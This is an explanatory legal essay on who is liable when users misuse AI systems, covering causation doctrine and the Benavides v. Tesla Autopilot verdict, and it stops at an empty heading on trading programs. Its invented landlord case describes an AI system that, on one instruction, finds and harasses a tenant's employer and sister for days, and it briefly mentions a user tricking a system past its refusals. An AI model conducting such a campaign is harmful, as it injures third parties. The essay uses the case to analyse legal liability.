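# When a User's Misuse of an AI System Becomes the Developer's Own Act

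## How the law decides whose act caused a harm

Liability for the misuse of AI systems is mostly a matter of tort law, which lets people injured by a civil wrong sue for money. The people who may have to pay are the developer, who builds the system, the deployer, who puts it into service (an employer running hiring software, for instance), and the user, who gives it instructions. One company is often both developer and deployer. American courts have decided most of the cases so far, but courts and legislatures in Singapore, the European Union and the United Kingdom have settled some of the same questions differently.

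Developers tend to reply that they only supplied a tool, which carried out its user's choice, so the user alone is responsible for the harm. This mere-tool defence is a good argument for a word processor that prints a threatening letter. It gets harder to make as a system gains autonomy (the share of the choices and actions leading to a result that the system makes without a person deciding them) and goal-directedness (the degree to which it selects its own means to an aim and adjusts them until it gets there). AI agents, software that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions in other systems, have a good deal of both. How much autonomy and goal-directedness it takes to defeat the defence is an open question, and judges are answering it with rules that lawyers developed for cases about trains, taxis and holes in the pavement.

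### Negligence, defects and causes

The injured person, called the plaintiff, usually sues for negligence, for a product defect, or for both. Negligence has four elements: a duty of care owed by the defendant, a breach of that duty, an actual injury, and a causal link between the breach and the injury.

Product liability depends much more on the state of the product than on how careful its maker was. A business that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes, even if it took every precaution. In an example from Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a private person who sells an old car to a neighbour is liable only for carelessness. The defect may lie in manufacture (one unit came out wrong), in the design of the whole line, or in inadequate warnings. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that design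 cases can look a lot like negligence cases, because courts ask whether a better alternative design existed. Software also fits the category awkwardly, since it resembles both goods and a service. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks AI systems are close enough to ordinary products that tort law needs only targeted changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

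Either way the plaintiff must prove causation. The Connecticut Supreme Court's *Brenda Snell v. Norwalk Yellow Cab, Inc., et al* (2019), a case about a stolen taxi, covers most of the relevant ideas. In December 2009 a driver named Johnley Sainval parked his cab at a housing complex in a high-crime part of Norwalk and went inside, leaving the keys in the ignition. Two teenagers who had been drinking and smoking marijuana took it for a joyride. In the next city the one driving fell asleep and hit the car in front. He then tried to escape by driving over the kerb, and struck a fire hydrant and Brenda Snell. Snell, whose medical costs ran to millions of dollars, sued Sainval and the cab company.

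Sainval's carelessness was plainly a factual cause of her injuries under the "but for" test, because without the keys there would have been no theft. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) gives juries a version of this test, under which conduct must be more than a remote or trivial factor in the harm and does not count if the same harm would have happened without it.

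Factual causes run back without end, so courts need a cut-off. They call it proximate cause, though they now often prefer the term "scope of liability". The Connecticut judges asked whether the harm was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk that the defendant's negligence created. The defendant need not have foreseen how the harm would come about, so it makes no difference that nobody could have predicted the fire hydrant.

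Many scholars argue that AI systems are too unpredictable for ordinary causation rules, because a developer cannot know what a model will output. Herbosch rejects this, and the proximate cause test gives him some support. It requires the developer to be able to foresee the general kind of harm, but not the particular sentence that caused it.

### When someone else's act comes in between

An intervening act is an act or event that occurs after the defendant's conduct and helps cause the harm. Most intervening acts leave the defendant liable. A superseding cause is an intervening act so unforeseeable or independent that courts do not hold the defendant liable for the harm. In a negligence case, the mere-tool defence is usually a claim that the user's misuse was a superseding cause.

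The usual guide is the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law made by state courts. Its publisher, the American Law Institute, is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. No court has to follow the Restatement, though many quote it as if it were a statute. The Restatement (Second) appeared in 1965, and the relevant volume of the Restatement (Third) in 2010.

Section 442 of the Restatement (Second) lists six considerations: whether the intervening act brought about a different kind of harm from the one the defendant's carelessness threatened; whether it looks extraordinary in hindsight; whether it arose independently of the situation the defendant had created; whether it was another person's act or failure to act; whether that person committed a legal wrong against the victim; and how blameworthy that wrong was. The section gives them no weights. In *Dew v. Crown Derrick Erectors,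 Inc*, a Texas case that split the state's supreme court over how to apply the list, Justice Brister (2006) called the factors "broad and rather amorphous". In cases of AI misuse, the factors favour different sides. A user who deliberately threatens someone is always a blameworthy wrongdoer, which favours the developer, but whether the threat was extraordinary, or independent of what the developer built, depends on the system.

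The later sections are more definite. Under section 447, another person's carelessness does not free a defendant who should have realised that someone might act that way. The California Supreme Court already applied this rule from the first Restatement. Section 448 reverses the starting point for intentional wrongs and crimes, which supersede the defendant's negligence unless the defendant realised, or should have realised, that the situation gave someone an opportunity to commit them and that someone might take it.

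Section 449 matters most for AI developers. If the likelihood that a third person will act in a certain way is "the hazard or one of the hazards which makes the actor negligent", then that act does not free the defendant from liability, whether it was innocent, careless or criminal. It is hard to dispute that someone who failed to take care, when the reason for care was that thieves might come, should not escape liability because a thief came.

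Section 442B gives the standard illustration. Someone who carelessly leaves a hole in a public sidewalk is liable if a passer-by clumsily bumps another person into it, but not if the passer-by shoves the victim in on purpose. The injuries are identical, but the risk of a deliberate push is not what makes a hole in a sidewalk dangerous. The Connecticut court compared this with real cases. A department store with a dark, unguarded car park in a high-crime area could be liable for a customer's murder during a robbery, because the risk of robbery was the reason to light it. A landowner with overgrown bushes was not liable for a sexual assault behind them, because nothing in his experience connected bushes with assaults.

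The wickedness of an intervening act does not by itself determine whose act caused the harm. In 1970 a California appeals court noted that the word "extraordinary" could mislead juries, because it can mean either unpredictable or unlike what ordinary people would do. Only the first meaning counts, because almost every serious crime is extraordinary in the second sense, and if that were the test, nobody would ever have a duty to guard against crime.

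The Restatement (Third) applies one test to nearly all of this. Under section 29, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", and section 34 applies the same limit when a force of nature or another person's independent act also helped to cause the harm. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, give the example of a defective car that stalls on a level crossing, where either a train engineer deliberately runs it down or a sinkhole opens and swallows it. Under section 34 the car's manufacturer escapes liability in both cases because neither event was among the risks that made the defect dangerous, and the engineer's malice matters only because it makes the collision improbable.

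Justice Ecker, concurring in *Snell v. Norwalk Yellow Cab, Inc* (2019), welcomed the simpler test but noted that it doesn't settle how broadly to describe the risk. An earlier Connecticut case shows how that description can affect the outcome. A thief took a car with the keys left in it, drove elsewhere, and committed an armed robbery and an assault. If the risk was "a thief will hurt someone", the assault falls within it. The judges described the risk as careless driving by a thief, and the owner won. Similarly, a plaintiff will describe a chatbot's risk as "users will use it to hurt people", while the developer will describe the specific, unusual thing this user did.

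Goldberg and Zipursky think section 34 misstates the law. They argue that, read with neighbouring provisions, it treats carelessly enabling another's wrong as ordinary negligence, which courts do not do. Their best example is a fertilizer manufacturer that knows determined terrorists can turn its product into a bomb. Under the Restatement (Third), it could owe damages to every bombing victim if it carelessly failed to reduce that risk. But when the Port Authority sued a fertilizer maker over the terrorist bombing of Port Authority buildings, a federal appeals court in 1999 rejected the claim on grounds of both duty and proximate cause. The Connecticut court declined to adopt section 34 because the plaintiff had raised it too late, but remarked that its own recent cases had moved towards it. A lawyer advising an AI developer therefore has to consider which state the case is in and whether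 a judge will treat the product like fertilizer or like a cab left with the keys in it.

### Foreseeable misuse and shares of blame

Foreseeable misuse is wrong use of a product that its maker should have expected and designed or warned against. Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) has the negligence version: conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's improper conduct. Goldberg and Zipursky's illustration is a man who hands his car keys to a friend he knows to be drunk. In product cases the same idea bears on whether the design was defective or the warning adequate. It means that "the user broke the rules" is seldom a complete answer. It can even hurt. To establish superseding cause before a California jury, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a defendant has to prove that:

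- the third party's misconduct came after its own conduct;
- a reasonable person would find that misconduct highly unusual;
- the defendant had no reason to expect it;
- the harm was of a different kind from the one its own conduct made likely.

A developer whose terms of use forbid harassment has shown in writing that it expected some.

A user's misuse can reduce the damages a defendant owes. Under comparative fault, the jury divides the damages according to each party's percentage of the blame. If Snell's damages were $1 million and a jury put 30 per cent of the blame on a careless defendant, that defendant would pay $300,000 in a state where each party owes only its own share.

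Older law did not divide liability by share of fault. A plaintiff who was even slightly careless could recover nothing. Defendants were jointly and severally liable, so the plaintiff could collect the whole sum from any one of them, usually the richest, however small its fault. Judges used superseding cause to spare defendants from this rule when their contribution was minor. Connecticut's legislature replaced joint liability with proportionate shares in reforms of 1986 and 1987, and in 2003 the state's supreme court abolished superseding cause for cases where the later act was merely careless. When a jury can hold a defendant liable for 10 per cent of the damages, a judge has much less reason to excuse it entirely. The Restatement (Third) explains the doctrine's decline in the same way.

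Snell's case shows where the old doctrine of superseding cause survives. A Connecticut statute forbids dividing damages between a careless party and a reckless or intentional one, so Sainval could not share the blame with the teenagers. The court held that he could therefore argue superseding cause. Much AI misuse is deliberate, so in a state with a rule like Connecticut's, the developer would often be liable for either all of the damages or none. In states that let juries compare negligent and intentional wrongdoers, *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) is probably right that an intervening cause will reduce a developer's share of the damages without eliminating it.

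### What a judge decides and what a jury decides

Most rulings against a company are not findings that it did wrong, though news reports often treat them that way. A defendant can begin by filing a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case based on the complaint alone. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then provide a remedy, so a plaintiff who survives the motion has not yet proved anything.

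The parties then exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. After that, either side can ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about any fact that matters, so a reasonable jury could decide only one way. If there is a genuine dispute, the case goes to trial, where a jury (or sometimes a judge alone) finds the facts and sets any damages. Appeal courts mostly look for legal mistakes.

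Juries normally decide whether a harm was foreseeable. In one Connecticut case, a landlord left broken concrete in a yard, and a child dropped a piece from a third-floor landing onto a smaller child. The trial judge gave the landlord summary judgment, but the higher courts reversed because a jury could reasonably find the injury foreseeable. The judges in *Snell* added that the landlord would undoubtedly have won summary judgment if an adult had dropped the concrete on purpose. A defendant therefore has the best chance of winning before trial when the misuse was deliberate, unless deliberate misuse was the risk the defendant should have guarded against. Judges decide whether the defendant owed a duty, which is why the fertilizer suit could fail without a trial. Goldberg and Zipursky criticize section 34 partly on the ground that its drafters meant to move such decisions from judges to juries.

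Juries have trouble applying these rules. Snell's jury found that Sainval's negligence was a proximate cause of her injuries but also that the accident was outside the scope of the risk he had created. She got a new trial because these findings contradict each other under Connecticut law.

### Two routes to the developer

In the situations discussed so far, the defendant was careless first and another person acted second. We call this the earlier-fault route. The plaintiff accepts that the user did the harmful thing but argues that the developer is still liable for a bad design, a missing safeguard or a poor warning. The rules on intervening acts, superseding cause and foreseeable misuse all apply to this route.

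Under attribution, by contrast, the plaintiff argues that the harmful act itself counts as the defendant's own, whoever or whatever physically carried it out. On this theory, the user's choice does not come between the defendant's act and the harm. *Snell* involved both routes. The claim against Sainval was for his own earlier fault. The cab company had not left the keys itself, but it conceded that it would be liable for whatever its driver owed.

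The company's liability was vicarious, meaning it was liable for another's wrong because of its relationship to that person. Employment is the most common such relationship. More generally, a legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Principals are usually not vicariously liable for independent contractors. An AI agent is not necessarily a legal agent, and Gabison and Xian doubt that today's systems can be, because agency requires both sides to consent and software cannot. A principal can also be directly at fault for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to supervise one, in which case the plaintiff's claim rests on the principal's own earlier fault.

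### One threat, three systems

An invented case shows how the routes lead to different answers as the system does more. Cole, a landlord, wants to frighten Ruth, a former tenant, into paying $1,800 she does not owe. He uses an AI system that its developer runs on its own servers. In the first version, Cole writes the threats and the system sends them. In the second, the system writes the threats and Cole approves each one before it is sent. In the third, Cole types a single instruction to get the money out of her. The system finds Ruth's employer and her sister, infers that Ruth fears for her job, and messages all three for days.

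| | Cole writes, system sends | System writes, Cole approves | System runs the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Cole | Cole | Cole |
| Who chose the means? | Cole | Cole chose threats, the system chose the words | The system |
| Who acted? | The system, on Cole's command each time | The system, on Cole's command each time | The system, on one instruction |
| Who could have stopped it? | Cole, before each message; the developer only by screening his messages | Cole, before each message; the developer by having the system refuse | Cole, by calling it off; the developer, on any of those days |

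The mere-tool defence is strongest when Cole writes the threats himself. Ruth's claim against the developer may then fail on factual causation, because he could have sent the same words from any email account, and the same harm would have followed.

Once the system writes the threats, that answer is less secure. A jury could find that Cole writes so poorly that Ruth would have laughed at threats he wrote himself. If the developer was careless to release a system that writes threats on request, it was careless because users might request them, so under section 449 Cole's malice does not prevent the developer from being liable. The developer has a much stronger defense if it trained the system to refuse such requests and Cole got around its safeguards with an ingenious trick. Either way, the argument for attributing the threats to the developer remains weak, because Cole read every message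 and adopted it as his own.

The campaign is harder for the developer to defend on both routes, though not hopeless. Cole did not know where Ruth worked, so factual cause is easy to show. The developer may not have foreseen messages to a sister, but harassment of a target is a foreseeable kind of harm, and the developer need not have foreseen the details. The superseding cause argument is also much weaker. Cole's only act between the system's release and Ruth's distress was to write one sentence. The product then ran for days as the developer had built it, and its own operation is not another person's act.

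Ruth would argue that only the developer is left to answer for the choice of her employer and her sister. The developer would reply that the system was working for Cole. Gabison and Xian's analysis supports that reply, because they treat whoever delegates the task as the principal, and Cole delegated it. The system's autonomy means the user did not make the choices, but a court would need some further reason, such as the developer's control over the running system, to attribute them to the developer.

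Ruth's harm raises another difficulty because the rules about holes and taxis developed in cases of physical injury, and American courts are warier of negligence claims for fear or lost wages alone. Herbosch notes that only a small fraction of AI uses involve physical injury.

Suppose, finally, that Ruth complains to the developer on the second day and it does nothing. Under the California test, a third party's misconduct can be a superseding cause only if it follows the defendant's. Cole's instruction came before this carelessness, so the developer could not claim the instruction as a superseding cause of anything Ruth suffers from that day on.

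## Driver assistance: Benavides v. Tesla

Ruth's case is invented, but a federal court in Florida has tried a real case about a much simpler machine, Tesla's Autopilot. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver took his eyes off the road while Autopilot was steering, and the crash killed a young woman and severely injured her boyfriend. Tesla used a version of the mere-tool defence, arguing that the driver was in charge of the car and so he alone caused the crash. In August 2025 a Miami jury rejected this defence and put a third of the blame on Tesla, which has appealed.

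### The crash on Card Sound Road

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Judge Beth Bloom, who sits on the federal trial court for southern Florida, set them out in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which sent the case to trial. George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, hoping its driving features would help on the 100-mile trip from Boca Raton to Key Largo. Autopilot combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which held a set speed and kept a distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The car also had a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

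On 25 April 2019 McGee was driving with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with almost no lighting, a few miles from home. Autopilot held the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, so he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. This overrode the cruise control, but Autosteer kept steering. About 66 seconds before the impact, the dashboard displayed a notice that the cruise control would not brake.

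McGee was on the phone to American Airlines, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He dropped the phone and bent down to find it as his Model S approached a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the painted line, the road's edge, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 150 feet away. The car ran the stop sign and hit the side of the Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo survived with serious injuries.

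McGee never denied his part in the crash. He told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. He later agreed that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at 62 mph.

The car's records showed that McGee had been inattentive before. When a driver ignored repeated prompts to hold the wheel, Autopilot locked him out for the rest of the drive. Tesla called this a strikeout, and McGee had 23 of them in three months of owning the car. Shifting into park and back into drive ended the lockout, so he often pulled over, did that, and kept using Autopilot. On the final trip, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

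### Why a level 2 system leaves the driver responsible

SAE, the engineering society formerly known as the Society of Automotive Engineers, sorts driving systems into six levels. Autopilot was a level 2 system.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment, as emergency braking does | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drive, with help |
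| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and correct the system at all times |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and can stop safely unaided | Nothing while those conditions last |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

The important boundary lies between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 system can do much of the physical work of driving, but the driver still has to watch for stop signs and, under SAE guidance, decides when and where to use the features. Experts for both sides accepted that the driver of a level 2 car is in control and responsible for what happens in it, and McGee testified that he had understood this.

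The levels describe how the work of driving is divided, not how well a manufacturer must design for a driver who does his part badly. Tesla's case depended on treating the level 2 label as an answer to both questions, while the plaintiffs had to show that the questions were separate.

### Three alleged defects

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla under strict product liability. Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. This test expressly covers foreseeable misuse. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving out that design made the product unreasonably unsafe. Tesla could rely on a Florida statute that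 requires juries to judge a product by the state of the art when it was made, which here meant 2019.

The first alleged defect was that drivers could use Autopilot outside its operational design domain, the conditions for which it was designed. Tesla's manual said Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on anywhere it could follow the lane. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that manufacturers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Cadillac had already done so with Super Cruise through geofencing, which restricts a system to permitted roads on a digital map.

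Tesla (2025), in its motion to overturn the verdict, replied that Cadillac's CT6 was the only car in 2019 with this limit, while more than 70 other models had driver assistance without it. Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so Cadillac had a special reason to limit the roads where it worked. Tesla added that geofencing would have kept a useful safety feature off many roads and reduced the data it could collect to improve the system. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla put off fixing known problems so that its cars could keep gathering that data.

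The second alleged defect was driver monitoring. Tesla inferred attention from pressure on the steering wheel, which a driver can easily apply while looking at the floor. The plaintiffs' crash expert, Alan Moore, thought a week's suspension after three forced disengagements would have prevented the crash. Tesla said only four cars at the time monitored drivers with cameras, and that sensing hands on the wheel was the industry norm.

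The third theory concerned the last few seconds before the crash. Moore testified that if the car had braked or sounded an alarm when it detected the obstacles, McGee could have avoided the crash or at least hit the Tahoe much more slowly. Tesla explained that the detections came from a "shadow mode", which recorded data for future development and had no connection to the brakes. The car's emergency braking was for vehicles ahead in the same lane. Tesla said that extending it to objects elsewhere would have made cars brake for things that weren't there and caused other crashes.

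Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, ran track tests to show that no 2019 car could have avoided the crash. Judge Bloom excluded his daytime tests, in which cars approached the rear of a target at 25 mph. She admitted his night-time tests, in which cars approached the side of a Tahoe at about 60 mph, although their driver assistance was switched off. Tesla justified this by saying McGee had disabled the relevant features by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs disagreed, and Judge Bloom left the question to the jury. Neither side disputed that Autopilot had remained at least partly engaged.

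The plaintiffs also brought a manufacturing-defect claim, arguing that it should survive because nobody had yet worked out how to classify mistakes in AI software. Judge Bloom called this argument "specious" and dismissed the claim because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from the one Tesla had meant to build. Herbosch's proposal to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect would require a different definition of the term from the one Bloom applied.

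### A warning that nobody read

Tesla's defence seemed strongest on the failure-to-warn claim. The owner's manual repeatedly warned drivers to watch the road and never to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee had not read it. In Florida, a manufacturer need not warn of obvious dangers, and a person who never read a warning usually cannot claim that its wording was inadequate.

Judge Bloom nevertheless let the claim go to trial. Tesla had described the danger as driving while distracted, which every licensed driver knows about. She thought the question was whether the danger of *relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision* was obvious, and that reasonable people could disagree about the answer. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. He knew he was responsible for the car, but he may not have known how little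 Autopilot would help if he failed to drive safely.

She treated the dashboard messages as instructions rather than warnings, because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but not that they might die if they didn't. The manual did say so, and its warnings seemed clear to her. But Tesla supplied the manual on the car's touchscreen, and Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other main expert, said that drivers had trouble finding the warnings there. If Tesla was responsible for McGee not having read the manual, it could not use that as a defence.

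Tesla's marketing also mattered because the plaintiffs could use it to show what an ordinary buyer would believe, which is the standard for whether a danger is obvious. Before McGee bought his car, Tesla ran a commercial saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, the chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. The plaintiffs couldn't show that these statements made McGee look away, because there was no evidence that he had seen the commercial, and he said Musk's claims had not affected his purchase. A separate claim for negligent misrepresentation failed because Benavides and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said.

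### Whether the driver was the only cause

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, even if Autopilot was defective. It had good evidence for this. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that drivers without Autopilot also reach for their phones and run that stop sign. Cummings agreed that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone in another car. A geofence would not have stopped him from pressing the accelerator.

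Judge Bloom answered that an injury can have several proximate causes. Florida's supreme court does not require an act to be "the exclusive or even the primary cause", so McGee's admission that he had failed as a driver didn't show that he alone was responsible. The experts' evidence was enough for a jury to conclude that Autopilot made drivers, including McGee, complacent, and that a better design would probably have had him watching the road. She accepted that no design could guarantee this, but the plaintiffs did not have to prove it with certainty to reach a jury.

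The same reasoning applies here as in the case of the taxi with the keys in it. A monitoring system exists because drivers stop paying attention, so if the monitoring was defective, a driver's inattention was the hazard that made it defective. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should be freed from liability before a jury had heard the case only if McGee's conduct was so "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre" that fairness demanded it. His conduct is hard to describe that way when Tesla's own software had recorded 23 earlier lapses.

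But foreseeability doesn't prove factual cause, and the plaintiffs' theories had different weaknesses on that point. Geofencing was feasible, since Cadillac had it, but nobody could be sure McGee would have behaved better without Autopilot. A car that braked for the Tahoe would have reduced the harm even if McGee wasn't paying attention, but it was doubtful that anyone could build one in 2019. The lockout theory may have been the strongest of the three, because it needed only a longer lockout for behaviour the car was already recording, not new technology. It still assumed that McGee would have watched the road if he had been forced to steer for himself.

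### The verdict and its arithmetic

After a two-week trial, the jury found for the plaintiffs on 1 August 2025. It held that both the defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) puts McGee's share of responsibility at 67 per cent and Tesla's at 33 per cent. McGee was not a defendant because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled (Fortune, 2025).

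The jury valued the plaintiffs' total losses at $129 million, and under comparative fault Tesla owed only its own share. The division, in millions of dollars, was as follows:

| | Benavides's estate | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensatory damages | 59.00 | 70.00 | 129.00 |
| Tesla's 33 per cent | 19.47 | 23.10 | 42.57 |
| McGee's 67 per cent | 39.53 | 46.90 | 86.43 |

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a plaintiff, and charged all of it to Tesla. This brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a report on the website CarComplaints, lists the same sums. More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punishment, and the remaining $42.57 million reflects its share in causing the harm.

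To win punitive damages in Florida, the plaintiffs had to prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than for proving a defect. For a car manufacturer, the conduct must show a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. Judge Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because Tesla had received the safety board's recommendation and had the technology to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, but had not done so. She also cited public statements that arguably misrepresented the system's limits.

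Tesla relied on *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court refused in February 2025 to allow a punitive damages claim over Autopilot. The court called the features "state-of-the-art" and found that they complied with industry standards. Judge Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it concerned permission to add the claim to a complaint, at an earlier stage with a thinner record, and because the court there appeared to lack the evidence she had of Tesla's knowledge and of what other manufacturers could do.

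### Tesla's challenge to the verdict

Four weeks after the verdict, Tesla asked Judge Bloom to set it aside, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It repeated that McGee was the sole cause and pointed out that his hands were on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator for at least the last 20 seconds. It argued that no car should have to stop when its driver is telling it to go. It also cited a Florida decision holding that a person's intentional misuse of a product can be the sole proximate cause of an injury.

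That last argument depends on what McGee intended. He chose to speed and use his phone, and he had learned how to reset the lockout, so some of his misuse was deliberate. But he didn't mean to hit anyone, so the Restatement's stricter rule for intentional wrongs does not fit him. If Florida courts extended that rule to every driver who knowingly broke an instruction, monitoring systems would have almost no legal significance, because most of the drivers they are meant to catch have knowingly broken one.

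Tesla also objected to the evidence, saying the plaintiffs had distracted the jury with Musk's predictions about future cars, unrelated accidents and accusations that Tesla had hidden crash data. Later, in October 2025, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

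Judge Bloom denied the whole motion in an order made public on 20 February 2026. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, she found that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. She had held before trial that a jury could reject the sole-cause defence, and she now held that this jury had ample grounds to do so.

### The appeal and the Florida bill

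The appeal (No. 26-10858) is before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. It was at the briefing stage in July 2026, when several outside groups filed arguments supporting Tesla.

The main business brief is the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with a tort-reform association, an insurers' association and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses. The groups say that a manufacturer does not insure the public against harm its customers cause. They argue that ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect geofencing or driver-monitoring cameras, so a car without these features could not fail the consumer-expectation test. They think Tesla had no duty to warn that distracted driving can kill. They also predict that manufacturers will abandon new safety features if adding one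 can create liability for the lack of others, a result they call an "innovation tax".

The argument about expectations is weaker than it looks. Few buyers would have expected a geofence, but the test is how safely they expected the car to perform, and McGee expected it to stop for a parked vehicle. How many ordinary buyers shared that belief is a question of fact. In Tesla's own German survey, 47 of 675 drivers (about 7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself, a result either side could cite. The groups also write that McGee "overrode every safety feature", though Autosteer was still steering.

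The innovation argument is stronger, especially against the braking theory. A manufacturer whose cars had to brake for every object their sensors detected might reasonably decide to detect fewer objects. The argument is weaker against a longer lockout, which a company can add cheaply while keeping the feature. Nobody in the case has measured whether verdicts like this one delay safety technology.

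The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, confined its brief to punitive damages. It contends that they are unavailable when a manufacturer met industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than someone else, and that all three were true of Tesla. It also sees a tension in punishing a company under strict liability, which requires no fault. The limit based on relative blame seems doubtful, because comparing Tesla with McGee does not show how culpable Tesla's own decisions were. The limit based on industry standards has solid support in Florida precedent, including *Banner*.

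Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Georgia and Alabama, asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's net compensatory damages. That limit would be $127.7 million, for a total of about $170 million. A limit of three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages would be $387 million, which would leave the punitive award unchanged. Tesla also says the parties agreed before trial to a cap of three times compensatory damages, Electrek (2026) reported. It also argues that the Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio, which would bring the total to about $85 million. The punitive award looks more vulnerable on appeal than the finding that Tesla was partly liable, because Tesla can challenge the award's size without showing that the jury misjudged the crash.

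Tesla's allies have also sought legislation. Florida Senator Tom Leek introduced Senate Bill 1616, which would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in the Senate's Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026, but a senator can file it again. Electrek noted that Leek is in line to become Senate president after the 2030 elections.

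### Why Tesla won in California

Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. In April a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb while she was using Autopilot on a city street. In October, in *Molander*, a Riverside County jury cleared Tesla over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree. Lee had been drinking, and Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on.

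One difference was who had been hurt. Hsu sought damages for an accident in which she was the inattentive driver, after Tesla had warned her not to use the feature on city streets. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had agreed to nothing, could not have read a warning, and had no fault for a jury to weigh. Marquette University Law School pointed this out before the Florida trial began.

The legal theories also differed. The *Molander* jury had to decide whether the car had a manufacturing defect, a type of claim Judge Bloom threw out in Florida. The Florida jury considered the design of the whole Autopilot line, with records showing that the system was on and that this driver had repeatedly ignored it. Because of the punitive claim, it also heard evidence about marketing and earlier warnings. Three verdicts on different facts can't establish which of these differences mattered most,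 but they do show that a jury can hold the manufacturer liable even when everyone agrees the driver was badly at fault.

### Whose driving it was

The jury divided the blame by percentage between two separate wrongs. McGee drove carelessly, and Tesla sold a defective product that helped cause his carelessness. The plaintiffs did not need to prove that Tesla ran the stop sign, and neither the jury nor Judge Bloom treated the driving as Tesla's own act.

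Autopilot had too little autonomy to make that argument attractive. McGee chose the road, the destination and, at the end, the speed, while the system chose small movements of the steering wheel. It didn't decide to pass the stop sign, because it wasn't designed to obey stop signs, and McGee knew that. Judge Bloom compared him to a captain, who is still responsible for the ship when he trusts his first mate, but she used the comparison only to show that McGee might have misunderstood Autopilot's limits.

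Autopilot's partial autonomy mattered because it made driver inattention more foreseeable. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, later found that Autopilot's weak checks on driver attention did not match how much control it took. Simple cruise control leaves the steering to the driver, which keeps him looking ahead most of the time. Autopilot steered well enough for a driver to relax, but not well enough for him to do so safely. The plaintiffs could therefore use the car's abilities as evidence against Tesla without claiming that the car was the driver. The defence law firm WSHB says later cases are likely to depend less on whether the driver made a mistake than on whether the manufacturer did enough to anticipate it.

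The claim would change with a level 3 system, because a driver who looked down at his phone while it was operating in its proper conditions might not be misusing it. If the car then ran a stop sign without asking him to take over, the manufacturer would have no careless driving to blame, and the plaintiffs could argue directly that the company's system had driven through the junction. A British statute has already moved responsibility for the driving away from the person behind the wheel in cars that the government authorises as self-driving.

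## Trading programs: Coscia, Thakkar, Quoine and Uniswap

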